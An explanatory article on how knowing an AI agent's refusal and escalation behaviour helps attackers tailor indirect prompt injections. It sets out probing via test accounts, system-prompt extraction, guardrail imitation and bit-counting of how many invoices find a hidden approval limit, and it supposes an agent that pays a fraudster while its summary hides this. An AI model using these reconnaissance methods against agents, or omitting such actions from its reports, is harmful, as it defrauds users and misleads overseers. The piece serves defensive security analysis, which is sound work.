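# How knowledge of an AI agent's refusals and escalations makes prompt injection more targeted

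## What are refusal, escalation and prompt injection?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things for its user, such as sending email, running commands or making payments. It has to read material that the user did not write, including web pages, incoming mail and files, and a stranger can plant an instruction in that material, which security researchers call prompt injection. The agent may follow the instruction, ignore it, refuse or escalate. Refusal means that the agent, or a filter around it, declines to continue. Escalation means that the agent stops and passes the decision to a person or a separate reviewing system. Both are meant to protect the user, but they follow patterns that outsiders can learn. Someone who knows which inputs make a particular agent follow an instruction, ignore it, refuse or escalate can tailor an injection to that agent instead of guessing.

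### How an agent works

An agent runs in a loop. It starts with a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a task from the user. At each step the model takes in everything so far and produces some text, usually with one or more tool calls. Ordinary software runs those calls and adds whatever comes back, say a search result or the body of an email, to the record. The model then takes in the longer record. The loop ends when a step contains no tool call. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injections, write the model's input at step t roughly like this:

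H_t = (s, u, a_1 … a_{t−1}, o_1 … o_{t−1})

Here s is the system prompt, u is the user's task, each a is an earlier action, and each o is an observation, which is something a tool returned. The agent has reason to trust s and u, but not the observations, which can come from anywhere. An injection replaces one observation with a contaminated version. Every later input contains all the earlier observations, so the planted text stays in the model's input until the run ends.

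All of this reaches the model as a single string of tokens (words and fragments of words). Developers divide the string with role tags, such as "system", "user" and "tool", which are supposed to carry different amounts of authority. OpenAI trains its models to rank system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. Under this scheme, the agent can use information from a web page but should not take instructions from it.

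The tags are a convention that the model learns, and nothing in the system enforces them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker slips a database command into an input such as a web form. Parameterised queries properly fix this, because they prevent the database engine from treating the input as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent, since it only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C concludes that there may never be a similar fix for prompt injection.

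Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, add measurements to this argument from how the models are built. They trained simple classifiers on models' internal states, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could pick up only the effect of the tags. When applied to injected text, the classifiers identified the role the text imitated rather than the role in its tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation doesn't show that every injection works by imitation, but it does make it hard to treat the tags as a security boundary.

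### Injection and jailbreaking

In David C's example of *indirect* prompt injection, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve it. The recruiter is honest, and the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) describes this kind of attack in detail and shows it working against Bing's chat assistant and other systems. In *direct* injection, the user enters the hostile text through the ordinary interface. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect injection as involving three parties (a user, an agent and an outside source), where the source gains influence over the agent despite having no legitimate authority over it.

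Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, regard it as a fundamentally different problem from prompt injection, though some of the same techniques work for both. Not everyone distinguishes between the two terms. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in OWASP's widely used list of security risks, defines the term broadly enough to include any user prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways.

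Refusing is a complete response to a jailbreak, because the request itself is bad. In an indirect injection, however, the user's request is reasonable, and the agent often needs the rest of the contaminated page or email to carry it out. If the agent stops, the attack fails, but the user's task doesn't get done either. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence which blocks attacks by dropping the user's task has not solved the problem.

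### Four things that can happen

In a constructed example, a company runs an accounts agent that reads incoming invoices, checks each one against a purchase order and pays it. The agent pays small invoices itself, but it holds any payment above a fixed, unpublished limit and asks the finance manager. A fraudster sends an invoice for work that nobody did, and the file contains text meant to make the agent skip the purchase order check.

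If the agent complies, it treats the invoice as genuine. If it ignores the text, it runs the check as usual, finds no purchase order, leaves the invoice unpaid and processes the rest. If it refuses, it stops, which may also leave a morning's worth of genuine invoices unpaid. If it escalates, the result depends on how the finance manager judges the request.

An agent that follows an injected instruction may still seem to the user to be working normally. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model built for agent work, grades the user's task and the injected task separately, because both can succeed in one run. The accounts agent could pay the fraudster as well as every genuine supplier, then mention only the suppliers in its closing summary.

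Attack success rate, the usual headline figure, is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the injected task, so ignoring, refusing and escalating all count as failed attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, reports refusals separately. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, its automated judge found that 23.2% of attacked runs were compromised and only 0.6% were refusals, so the great majority of failed attacks on that model failed without a refusal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of attacked runs, but the attacks still disrupted its work, reducing the share of user tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%.

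Developers generally want the agent to ignore the injection and finish the job. Beam's developers explicitly instruct it to do this. OpenAI likewise wants an agent to refuse a user who asks for something forbidden, but to ignore a malicious instruction in a tool's output. Training does not always produce this behavior. *PIPETTE* explains that an agent given one score for a whole run can learn to abandon the task whenever anything looks suspicious, which lowers the attack success rate but leaves the user's task unfinished.

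Ignoring and refusing may also have different causes inside the model. Ye and colleagues argue that a model that recognises text as tool output will ignore commands in it however they are phrased, whereas a model that has memorised familiar attacks will refuse those and fail on new ones. If they are right, a refusal is a clue to an outsider that this wording resembles something in the training data and that another wording might not.

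### Who decides

The model, a guardrail (a filter or classifier outside the main model), a fixed permission rule or a person can decide the outcome. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that uses all four. One classifier scans what the tools return and, if the content looks like an injection, attaches a warning before the model reads it. When the model proposes an action, an allowlist (a list of actions an agent may take without asking) permits actions such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder are also allowed. Everything else goes to a second classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the tools' output, so hostile text in a web page cannot influence it directly. If this classifier blocks an action, the model gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After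 three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attempts to extract a user's information from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, a check named Safe Url looks for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. If it finds any, it either escalates by showing the user what would be sent and asking for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try something else.

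The person is not necessarily the strictest of these judges. Claude Code's users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, by Anthropic's count, and the company built the new mode partly because people who click "approve" all day stop reading. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so we can't tell from this figure how many dangerous ones users would approve. Still, the high approval rate suggests that an escalation's usefulness is limited by how carefully the person reads it.

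For someone trying to predict an agent, the deciders differ mainly in how consistent they are. A payment limit treats the same amount the same way every time, so an attacker who has learned the limit can rely on it until the company changes it. A model is less consistent. One email injection that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked in half of the tests, even though the user request was the same each time. Guardrails also react to wording, and a provider can update them quickly once it has seen a new attack. A finance manager is also hard to predict, because they may remember the sender's name or call someone to check.

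### What the attacker can see

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) calls attacks that rely on poisoned pages passive, because the attacker plants the content and then cannot control whether or when an agent reads it. The attacker usually doesn't see the session in which that happens either. Experiments tend to give attackers more information. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which participants could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and saw which tools the agent had used. The organisers say this is more than a real attacker would normally have. An outsider would need separate reconnaissance to learn, for instance, the names of the agent's tools.

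However, many agents are products that anyone can sign up for. An attacker can open an account, have the agent read their own page, and watch what it does. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) says the company uses its monitors partly to catch people testing injections on its platform before they use them on others. David C expects attackers to have to refine their attacks, and advises defenders to watch for failed tool calls as a possible early sign.

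A test account still only partly matches the victim's. Claude Code's second classifier works from a template that is the same for every customer, with slots where each customer can set trusted systems, extra prohibitions and exceptions. What an attacker learns about the template will also hold for the victim's account, but what they learn about the slots will hold only if the victim has kept the defaults. The limit in the invoice example is one of these local settings. A fraudster who buys the same accounting software could find out how it handles suspicious text, but not what limit this company has set.

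Researchers sort attackers by what they know and whether they can try again. A static attacker writes the injection in advance and never queries the agent. A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the injection to get past it. An iterative-adaptive attacker tries an injection, observes the result and revises the injection, as many times as the query budget allows. The two longer names come from *PIPETTE*, where He and colleagues adopted them because machine-learning researchers used "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers used it for attackers who refine by trial and error. Their paper on task alignment, from a few months earlier, used plain "adaptive" for the trial-and-error kind.

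An attacker can be defence-adaptive without being iterative-adaptive, or the reverse. Someone who reads a leaked configuration file and sends a single email is only defence-adaptive. Someone who makes repeated attempts on a test account without knowing what filter is in place is only iterative-adaptive. The attacker in *PIPETTE* is both. It knows the defence, sees the full record of every attempt, and uses search methods that can take hundreds of attempts on one task. This is a sensible way to stress-test a defence, but an outsider attacking a stranger's agent is likely to have less knowledge and access.

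Back to the fraudster, who would like to know the payment limit. Without it, every choice of amount is a gamble. A large invoice lands in front of the finance manager, and one sceptical look could finish the scheme, while a tiny invoice may slip through but is hardly worth sending. With the limit in hand, the fraudster bills just below it. The planted text still has to get past the model and any guardrail, but the finance manager never sees the payment, and the permission rule has worked exactly as the company wrote it. (It has not become worthless. It still caps the loss on each invoice, which is why OpenAI recommends similar controls for agents, by analogy with the fixed ceilings that companies put on a support worker's refunds.)

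The fraudster could learn the approval limit from a leaked policy document. Without one, they could send invoices of different sizes and note which ones the company pays at once and which ones it holds for approval. Each result rules out some possible limits, and we can calculate how many.

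## How do outsiders learn how an agent behaves?

Companies publish a good deal about when their agents stop and ask. It makes sense for the fraudster to read this first, because sending test invoices takes time and may attract attention.

### What companies publish

In November 2025 OpenAI explained that ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on websites, asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. ChatGPT also asks users to approve certain links before it opens them, especially on websites that ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. On sensitive sites the agent works in "Watch Mode" and pauses if the user switches tabs.

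OpenAI has a good reason to publish this, since users need to know what to expect if they are to read each confirmation carefully and watch the agent at work on a bank's site. But an attacker can read the same page and learn which kinds of action a person will probably see before they happen. The exact boundaries are harder to learn. In a shorter guide for users, OpenAI writes that it "often" designs agents to ask before important actions, such as sending an email, which leaves room for exceptions.

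Engineering posts can be more exact. Anthropic's post on Claude Code's auto mode, for example, gives the numbers of blocked actions that make the software stop the agent. These numbers are trustworthy when published, but the company can change them later without telling anyone.

Many developers also publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how they want a model to act, and a system card, which reports safety tests on a new model. The model may fall short of its specification. Test results show what a model did, but mostly as averages. An outsider could learn from the *INFUSE* figures that Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever refused an injection, but not which injections it followed.

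Open-source agent code is the most precise source an outsider can read. It typically contains the default allowlist, the order in which the checks run, and often the system prompt, all in the form the agent uses. But a company can change the defaults when it installs the agent, so the public code may not match the agent it runs.

Open model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) let anyone run the model on their own machine. They can try as many inputs as they like without a provider monitoring them, and they can examine the model's internal states, as Ye and colleagues did when they measured role confusion. But what they learn may not apply to a deployed agent, because the company may have trained the model further, given it a different system prompt or put a guardrail in front of it.

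None of this reading gives the fraudster the payment limit, because the company chose that number itself and kept it private.

### What the agent gives back

Someone with a test account can learn more by using the agent. The security group OWASP argues in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that attackers will almost certainly be able to work out many of a system's guardrails just by sending it messages and observing the results. This is practitioners' judgement, and the entry offers no measurements to support it, but it is plausible.

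Outsiders can infer some of an agent's rules from the wording of its refusals. In one of OWASP's examples, a system prompt tells the model to answer any request for information about another user with the same fixed sentence. Anyone who gets that sentence a few times can guess the rule without seeing the prompt. If the model writes its own refusal, it may include a reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not be the real cause.

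A notice of a blocked tool call shows that the model tried to make the call and that something outside the model stopped it. If the product shows users the reason for the block, as well as passing it to the model, an attacker with a test account can read it.

Error codes can reveal which part of the system blocked a request. A permission error from the payment software suggests a fixed rule, whereas a content-filter code suggests a guardrail. Ordinary software produces these codes, so they are more consistent than a model's explanations, though one generic code may cover several causes. Some codes specifically report refusals, and Anthropic has published a string that triggers a refusal so that developers can test how their software handles one.

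Outsiders learn more from a score than from a code. Suppose a guardrail rates each input from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Inputs that score 0.51 and 0.98 get the same plain refusal, but anyone who can see the scores knows that only the first was close to passing. A score is only as informative as the guardrail that produced it, and it doesn't show what the main model would have done with the input.

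A reasoning trace can show whether the model noticed an injection. An agent that recognised the planted text and ignored it acts just like one that overlooked it, though the second may be easier to fool next time. Researchers have tested whether seeing the trace helps attackers succeed. But a trace is imperfect evidence of how a model decides, because the text a model writes before answering doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. Providers may also show only a summary of the trace, or nothing.

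Response time is the crudest of these signals. A filter that rejects an input before the main model runs may respond unusually fast, while a request that needs a person's approval could take hours. Server load and reply length also affect timing, so one quick answer is weak evidence of a filter.

Any single observation can mislead, because models are inconsistent. Someone who tried an injection that works half the time, like the email one reported to OpenAI, could conclude from one attempt that it always works or that it never does.

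An outsider can also ask the agent about itself. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, Meiri (2026) draws on research into more than 170 real assistants by his team at the security company Akamai. He writes that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information but still reveal its tools, its sources and the limits of what it will do. He doesn't say how many of the assistants did this, and Akamai is about to release a detector for this kind of questioning, so his account is better evidence that it happens than of how often. *Just Ask* (2026), a study of system-prompt extraction, describes similar behavior in search assistants such as Perplexity, which resisted direct requests but still disclosed what they were set up to do.

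Another Akamai researcher, Amit (2026), uses an invented case in *From Recon to Free Flights* to illustrate why such details might matter. An AI travel agent has instructions not to confirm a booking without a successful payment on record. An attacker who learns this rule knows what the agent needs to see, and gets a free flight because the booking software never checks the payment itself. Because the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often real agents would fail this way. The weakness would remain even if the rule were secret, since someone could still guess it.

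### System prompts

The system prompt is part of the model's input, so the model can repeat or paraphrase it to a user. Security researchers call this system-prompt leakage. An outsider may not have to extract the prompt, because people have already posted many system prompts online. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) used data from three public collections on GitHub. But a posted prompt may be out of date, and the reader often can't tell whether it was ever complete.

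OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. It warns that attackers who see these numbers could get around the limits. That depends on how the limits are enforced. If the bank's software rejects any transaction that would take a customer over $5,000 a day, knowing the figure only helps someone stay under it. If the prompt is the only safeguard, an attacker who knows the limit can try to persuade the model to ignore that specific rule.

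OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The underlying mistake is to put a password in the prompt, or to let the model decide who counts as an administrator, so that a leaked description of user roles helps someone act as one. OWASP wants developers to move permission checks into ordinary software that applies them the same way every time.

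The entry describes the system prompt as not secret, but it also describes a system's internal decision rules as confidential. These statements conflict unless developers keep confidential rules out of the prompt. For the accounts agent, that would mean storing the payment limit in the payment software, where the model has no access to it and so cannot repeat it.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list in August 2026, in which this entry has become "Hidden Context Exposure". The tutorial site behind Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the category now covers any context not intended for users that an attacker can read back. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from a security-training company, also counts context that an attacker infers or reconstructs, and recommends designing systems as if all of it were discoverable. Meiri lists refusal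 mechanisms and workflow rules among the things the category covers. On that reading, much of what this kind of attacker wants to know about an agent now falls under one heading. (Anyone looking this up may find the old version. Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide updated in November 2026, noted that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the 2025 entries.)

The broader category suits agents because their hidden context includes tool schemas, the descriptions of each tool's name and inputs that a model is given. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker obtains only the schemas. Nobody breaks a rule, but the attacker can now write real tool names and parameters into a later injection.

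*Just Ask* reports success in recovering prompts from all 41 models tested, including 12 that are available only through their providers' programming interfaces. The models differed mainly in how many turns of conversation it took. Refusal templates, stock wordings for declining a request, appeared mostly in the prompts of frontier models, the most capable ones.

A score of 41 out of 41 suggests developers should plan for leaks, but it doesn't mean every recovered prompt is accurate. A model can produce convincing instructions that nobody gave it, and an outsider usually has no original to compare them with. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* found that extraction gets worse when prompts are longer and more structured, and when the attacker sees only part of the output. Agents tend to have long prompts full of tool descriptions and conditional rules,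 so results from simple chatbots probably overstate what an outsider can get from an agent.

Even a perfect copy of the developer's instructions would not show how reliably the model follows them or what a separate guardrail does afterwards.

### Copying a guardrail

A more ambitious outsider might try to build an imitation of the guardrail and study it in private. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the guardrails of three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only the systems' responses. They reported a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees.

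The 92% rate comes from a single-choice test of values that covers nine philosophical and ethical dimensions. It doesn't measure how often the copy and the original would make the same decision about an input. Two systems could give nearly identical answers to questions about ethics and still block quite different requests.

The study's toxicity scores are closer to what an attacker would want to know, but on these the copies matched the originals less well. The scores rate how harmful a system's output is, and lower is better. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the safety classifier LlamaGuard gave ChatGPT 0.025 and its copy 0.201. The gap was wider for Qwen3, which scored 0.054 against its copy's 0.294. The copies came closer on a set of prompt injections, where ChatGPT scored 0.164 and its copy 0.219.

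With GPT-4o as the judge, all three copies scored slightly better than the originals on the injections. This difference means little, because the ranking depends on the judge and the scores are averages. A copy could match the original's average exactly and still respond differently to the particular injection an attacker is preparing, which is the only one that matters to that attacker.

It's also unclear which part of each product the copies imitate. Yao and colleagues describe each product as a language model followed by a guardrail, but they saw only the final output. If ChatGPT declined a request, either the model's own training or the filter after it might have been responsible, and the response alone doesn't show which. The safest interpretation is that the copies roughly imitate each product's overall pattern of refusals.

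This may not matter much to someone who only wants to predict whether ChatGPT will answer. It matters more when a company builds an agent on the same model and adds its own guardrail, because the copy contains no information about that guardrail. The study also worked with text responses and did not test whether attacks prepared on a copy succeed more often against the original. It shows that a commercial system's refusals can be imitated with few resources, but leaves open how much the imitation would help with an injection against an agent.

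### The view from outside the session

Attackers can practice on test accounts and copies, but they usually can't see the session when the injection reaches its real target. They have to judge from outside effects, such as whether an email arrives or a web server records a visit. The table compares the two views in the invoice example. It assumes that the test account displays the agent's full record and that the invoice is above the payment limit only in the last row.

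| What the agent does | What a tester sees in their own account | What the fraudster sees from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the planted text | The skipped check and the payment | Money arrives, probably soon |
| Ignores it | A failed purchase order check, then normal work | No money, perhaps a query about the order |
| Refuses | A refusal, and a run that stops | No money |
| Escalates | A request for approval | Nothing at first, then money, a phone call or more silence |

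The fraudster can tell that the attack worked when the money arrives, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If no money arrives, the fraudster can't tell whether the agent refused, the agent ignored the text, or a finance manager said no. The company might not have processed the invoice yet, or the email might be in a spam folder.

An attacker who plants an injection on a web page they control faces the same difficulty. Their server can record that something fetched the page, but the visitor may have been the agent, a search engine or a curious person. The attacker learns nothing more unless the agent does something else they can see. OpenAI's Safe Url check makes the outcome even harder to determine. When it detects that a user's information is about to be sent to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or asks the user, so the third party receives the information only if the user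 is asked and agrees.

Outsiders can infer some of the missing information from delays. Suppose a fraudster is also a genuine supplier to the company and has sent it honest invoices for years. The company has always paid invoices under $2,000 within minutes, while those over $3,000 have taken a day or two. The simplest explanation is that a person approves the larger ones and that the limit is somewhere between $2,000 and $3,000. A slow bank could produce the same pattern once or twice, but probably not for years.

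## How much does one refusal or escalation reveal?

The supplier has narrowed the payment limit to a range of about $1,000 using only honest invoices. To see how many more invoices it would take to find the exact limit, suppose it is a whole number of dollars from $2,000 to $3,023. That gives 1,024 possibilities, a convenient number because it halves evenly ten times. The agent pays any invoice up to the limit and escalates any invoice above it.

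If the agent pays an invoice for $2,512, the limit is at least that much, and if the agent escalates it, the limit is lower. Either way, 512 possible limits remain. A second invoice in the middle of those leaves 256, and after ten truthful answers only one is left.

### Counting in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. The fraudster needs ten such answers, so the search starts with ten bits of uncertainty. In general, K equally likely possibilities carry log2 K bits of uncertainty, which is how many times you have to halve K to reach 1.

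A yes/no answer gives less than one bit when the outcome is predictable. Suppose the fraudster sends an invoice so small that only 10 of the 1,024 possible limits would make the agent escalate it. An escalation would reveal a great deal, but it would happen only about 1% of the time. The usual result, a payment, would rule out just those ten limits. If q is the chance of an escalation, the average information in a truthful answer is

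h(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

which comes to about 0.08 bits here.

Mutual information extends this to any kind of signal. It is the average amount by which seeing a signal Z reduces uncertainty about a hidden fact T:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the hidden fact T, in bits, before seeing the signal Z, and H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them, which is zero if the signal is unrelated to the hidden fact.

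A signal with n distinguishable outcomes can give at most log2 n bits. Someone with a test account who can tell whether the agent complied, ignored the instruction, refused or escalated learns at most two bits per attempt. An outsider who sees only whether money arrives learns at most one bit. An escalation notice that quotes the limit would give the fraudster all ten bits at once.

How much an outsider learns on average from watching for refusals also depends on how common refusals are. In the *INFUSE* benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused far less often than injections succeeded against it. If an outsider's attempts went the same way, watching for refusals would give at most 0.05 bits per attempt, compared with up to 0.78 bits from watching for successful injections.

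The ten-bit starting point probably overstates the fraudster's uncertainty, because people tend to choose round numbers. If the fraudster thinks there is an even chance that the limit is exactly $2,500, and treats the other values as equally likely, the uncertainty drops to about six bits. A payment at $2,500 and an escalation at $2,501 would confirm that guess. The fraudster may not need the exact limit. Five truthful answers narrow it to 32 neighbouring values, and billing at the lowest of them gives up at most $31.

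Each escalation also risks exposing the fraudster, which bits don't measure. In an even search, about half of the ten invoices would go to the finance manager. The fraudster could choose smaller amounts, so that only one invoice in ten is likely to go to the manager, but each answer would then give only 0.47 bits on average. The search would take about 21 invoices, with about two escalations instead of five. A manager who looks closely at each escalation therefore gives the fraudster a reason to choose invoices that reveal less.

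### When some answers are wrong

The payment rule itself may never make a mistake, but the fraudster has to infer its decisions from timing, and a slow bank or a quick manager can make one outcome look like the other. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, study searches in which each answer has the same chance p of being wrong. The most information such an answer can give is

I(p) = 1 − h(p)

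If 11% of answers are wrong, each answer gives about half a bit of information, so learning ten bits takes at least 20 answers. If half are wrong, the answers give no information.

Twenty is a floor, and a reliable search costs more. Gu and Xu work out how many noisy comparisons it takes to find a position in a sorted list, which is the fraudster's problem in another form. With K possibilities and a permitted error of ε, the number is roughly

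(1 − ε) log2 K / I(p) + 2 log2(1/ε) / ((1 − 2p) log2((1 − p)/p))

The second part is roughly the number of extra questions needed to confirm the result. With 1,024 possible limits, 11% wrong answers and a 1% chance of settling on the wrong limit, the total is about 25 questions. This is a rough estimate, because the formula becomes exact only for very long lists.

Repeating a question helps here because the errors are independent. If the same invoice always produced the same wrong answer, sending it again would reveal nothing new. Gu and Xu mention a stricter version of the sorting problem that allows only one comparison of each pair, and in that version no method can reliably sort the whole list.

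A company could make its agent err at random, which would raise the number of invoices a fraudster needs to find the limit from 10 to perhaps 25, but the mistakes would be costly. With an 11% error rate, the agent would send about one in nine small, legitimate invoices to the finance manager and pay about one in nine large ones without asking anybody. A fraudster could also skip the search and send a large invoice, with a one-in-nine chance that the agent pays it.

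### A minimum for any number of possibilities

The same reasoning gives a minimum for other hidden rules:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log2 K − 1) / I

N is the number of observations, and K is the number of equally likely possibilities. The attacker accepts a chance ε of naming the wrong one. I is the most information, in bits, that one observation can give.

This is a form of Fano's inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains it through the uncertainty that remains after the attacker guesses. Learning whether the guess is right takes at most one bit. In the share ε of cases where it is wrong, finding the right possibility among the others takes at most log2 K more bits. The observations have to supply the rest, which is the top line of the formula.

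For 1,024 limits and a 1% chance of error, the minimum is 9 truthful answers, or 18 if each answer gives half a bit. These figures are a little lower than the earlier ones because the formula gives a minimum that holds for every possible strategy, and there may be no strategy that achieves it.

The minimum also applies to attackers who choose each question based on earlier answers. The standard proof assumes that each answer depends only on the hidden rule, the current question and new randomness. This is not true of every agent. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, counts blocked actions, so its later behavior depends on earlier attempts. Even then, an observation with only two possible outcomes gives at most one bit of information.

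If the range of possible limits doubles, the fraudster needs only one more truthful answer to find the limit, and a range of a million takes only about 20. Halving the information in each answer, however, doubles the minimum number of answers needed. A company that wants to protect a numerical limit therefore gains more by making each outcome less informative than by choosing the limit from a wider range.

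Hidden text holds much more information to recover, at least in theory. A 100-token instruction drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would hold about 1,560 bits, so recovering it from yes/no answers would take more than 1,500 of them. Real instructions take fewer because they are far more predictable than random tokens. If the model repeats its system prompt, one reply is enough.

### Measurements on language models

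Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to measure how the number of queries an attack needs changes as a model reveals more. They tested three kinds of attack: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and "relearning" (recovering text that a model was supposedly made to forget). None of these is an indirect injection against an agent, so the results apply to the accounts agent only by analogy. The seven models were GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in the paper), DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4, all well behind today's strongest systems.

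The attacker saw the model's answer in all four conditions. In two of them it also saw either the reasoning trace or the model's token probabilities, and in another it saw both. Two of the attack methods used each reply to choose the next attempt, while a third repeatedly paraphrased the same request regardless of the reply. Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack at 2,000 queries.

When the attacker saw only the model's answers, a successful attack took about a thousand queries. Token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and the full reasoning trace cut it to a few dozen. These are round figures, and the paper's results section puts the reduction from showing both extra signals at roughly tenfold, while its conclusion gives a range from tenfold to a hundredfold.

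Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how much information each reply gave about whether the attack had succeeded, and plotted this on logarithmic scales against the number of queries needed. A slope of −1 would mean that doubling the information halves the queries. For the attacks that used feedback, each model's average slope was between −1.03 and −0.97. For the paraphrasing attack, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, which makes sense because that attack doesn't use the extra information.

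The paper's text slightly overstates the fit. It describes all the adaptive slopes as statistically indistinguishable from −1, with p-values above 0.05, but the smallest p-value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039. With several tests across seven models, one such result could easily be chance.

A bigger difficulty is that the information estimates are hard to interpret. Kaneko and Baldwin define success as something anyone can compute from the model's reply. An attacker who sees the whole reply therefore already knows whether that attempt worked, and token probabilities can't add anything to that. They may well help the attacker choose the *next* attempt, but the estimates are meant to measure something else. The measured differences may partly reflect how much the estimator, a small language model trained for the purpose, learned from each kind of signal. The query counts don't depend on these estimates,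 so they are the stronger evidence.

Seeing the reasoning may help attackers much less when the target is an agent. Kurakin and colleagues found in 2026 that access to it lowered attack resistance after 150 attempts by only 2 to 12 percentage points.

### Where the headline formula fails

Kaneko and Baldwin presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The main theoretical result in its abstract is a minimum number of queries:

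N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I

Suppose the fraudster knows that the limit is either $2,500 or $2,800, and will accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the wrong one. If the agent's answers are always right, the fraudster can find out which with a single invoice for $2,600. But the formula gives log2(1,000) / 1, or about 10 queries, so it can't be a true minimum.

The error is in one step of the proof. By Fano's inequality, the attacker has to gain at least the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the permitted error leaves behind. Kaneko and Baldwin put an upper limit of log2(1/ε) on what is left behind, and then treat that same amount as information the attacker must gain. Scarlett and Cevher warn that yes/no questions need a more exact form of the inequality, which for two equally likely possibilities gives

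N ≥ (1 − h(ε)) / I

With ε at 0.001 and a truthful one-bit answer, the result is 0.99, so one query is enough.

The formula is still inaccurate when some answers are wrong. Gu and Xu analyse an attacker who repeats a yes/no question until the combined answers are convincing enough. If 11% of answers are wrong and the permitted error is 0.001, this takes about five answers on average, while the headline formula gives 20. The table compares the two for the same permitted error.

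| What the attacker wants to learn | Headline formula | Answers that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two limits, answers always right | 10 | 1 |
| Which of two limits, 11% of answers wrong | 20 | About 5 on average |
| Which of 1,024 limits, answers always right | 10 | 10 |
| Which of about a million limits, answers always right | 10 | 20 |

The match in the third row is a coincidence. The headline formula contains the permitted error but not the number of possibilities, and here 1/ε happens to be close to 1,024.

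The minimum for K possibilities, which Kaneko and Baldwin derive in the same paper, is sound. When K is large enough, the headline formula follows from it and is true, though often far too low, as in the last row. Part of the formula's scaling also holds when answers are noisy. Gu and Xu's count also grows with log2(1/ε), and for very unreliable answers it rises in inverse proportion to the information in each one. In that range, the headline formula is too high by a factor of about four.

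Kaneko and Baldwin report that none of their adaptive attacks needed fewer queries than the formula gives. This doesn't prove that the formula gives a true minimum, because all the attacks they tried may have been inefficient. Their estimation methods are also designed not to overstate I, and underestimating I makes the minimum look too high. A provider that used this number to cap attempts could therefore allow too many.

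### Learning the rule or finding one input that works

Every calculation so far assumes that the attacker wants to know the rule, but often it's enough to find one input that gets through. The fraudster already knows that the company pays $1,000 invoices without asking anyone, so they could avoid the finance manager by sending a false invoice for $1,000, without searching for the limit.

An attacker can also find wording that works without learning anything from failed attempts. Suppose one in fifty plausible phrasings of an injection works on a particular agent, and the attacker tries them at random. After 35 attempts, the attacker has a better-than-even chance of having succeeded, but still has almost no idea why the other phrasings failed. Feedback can speed up the search.

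Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) made this distinction for spam filters. Earlier work had assumed that the spammer knew the filter exactly. Lowd and Meek asked what a spammer could learn by sending messages to a test account and seeing which ones the filter blocked. The spammer starts with one message that gets through and one that doesn't, and wants to get an advertisement past the filter with as few changes as possible, since each change makes it a worse advertisement. Because the spammer already has a message that gets through, test messages are needed only to find one closer to the original advertisement.

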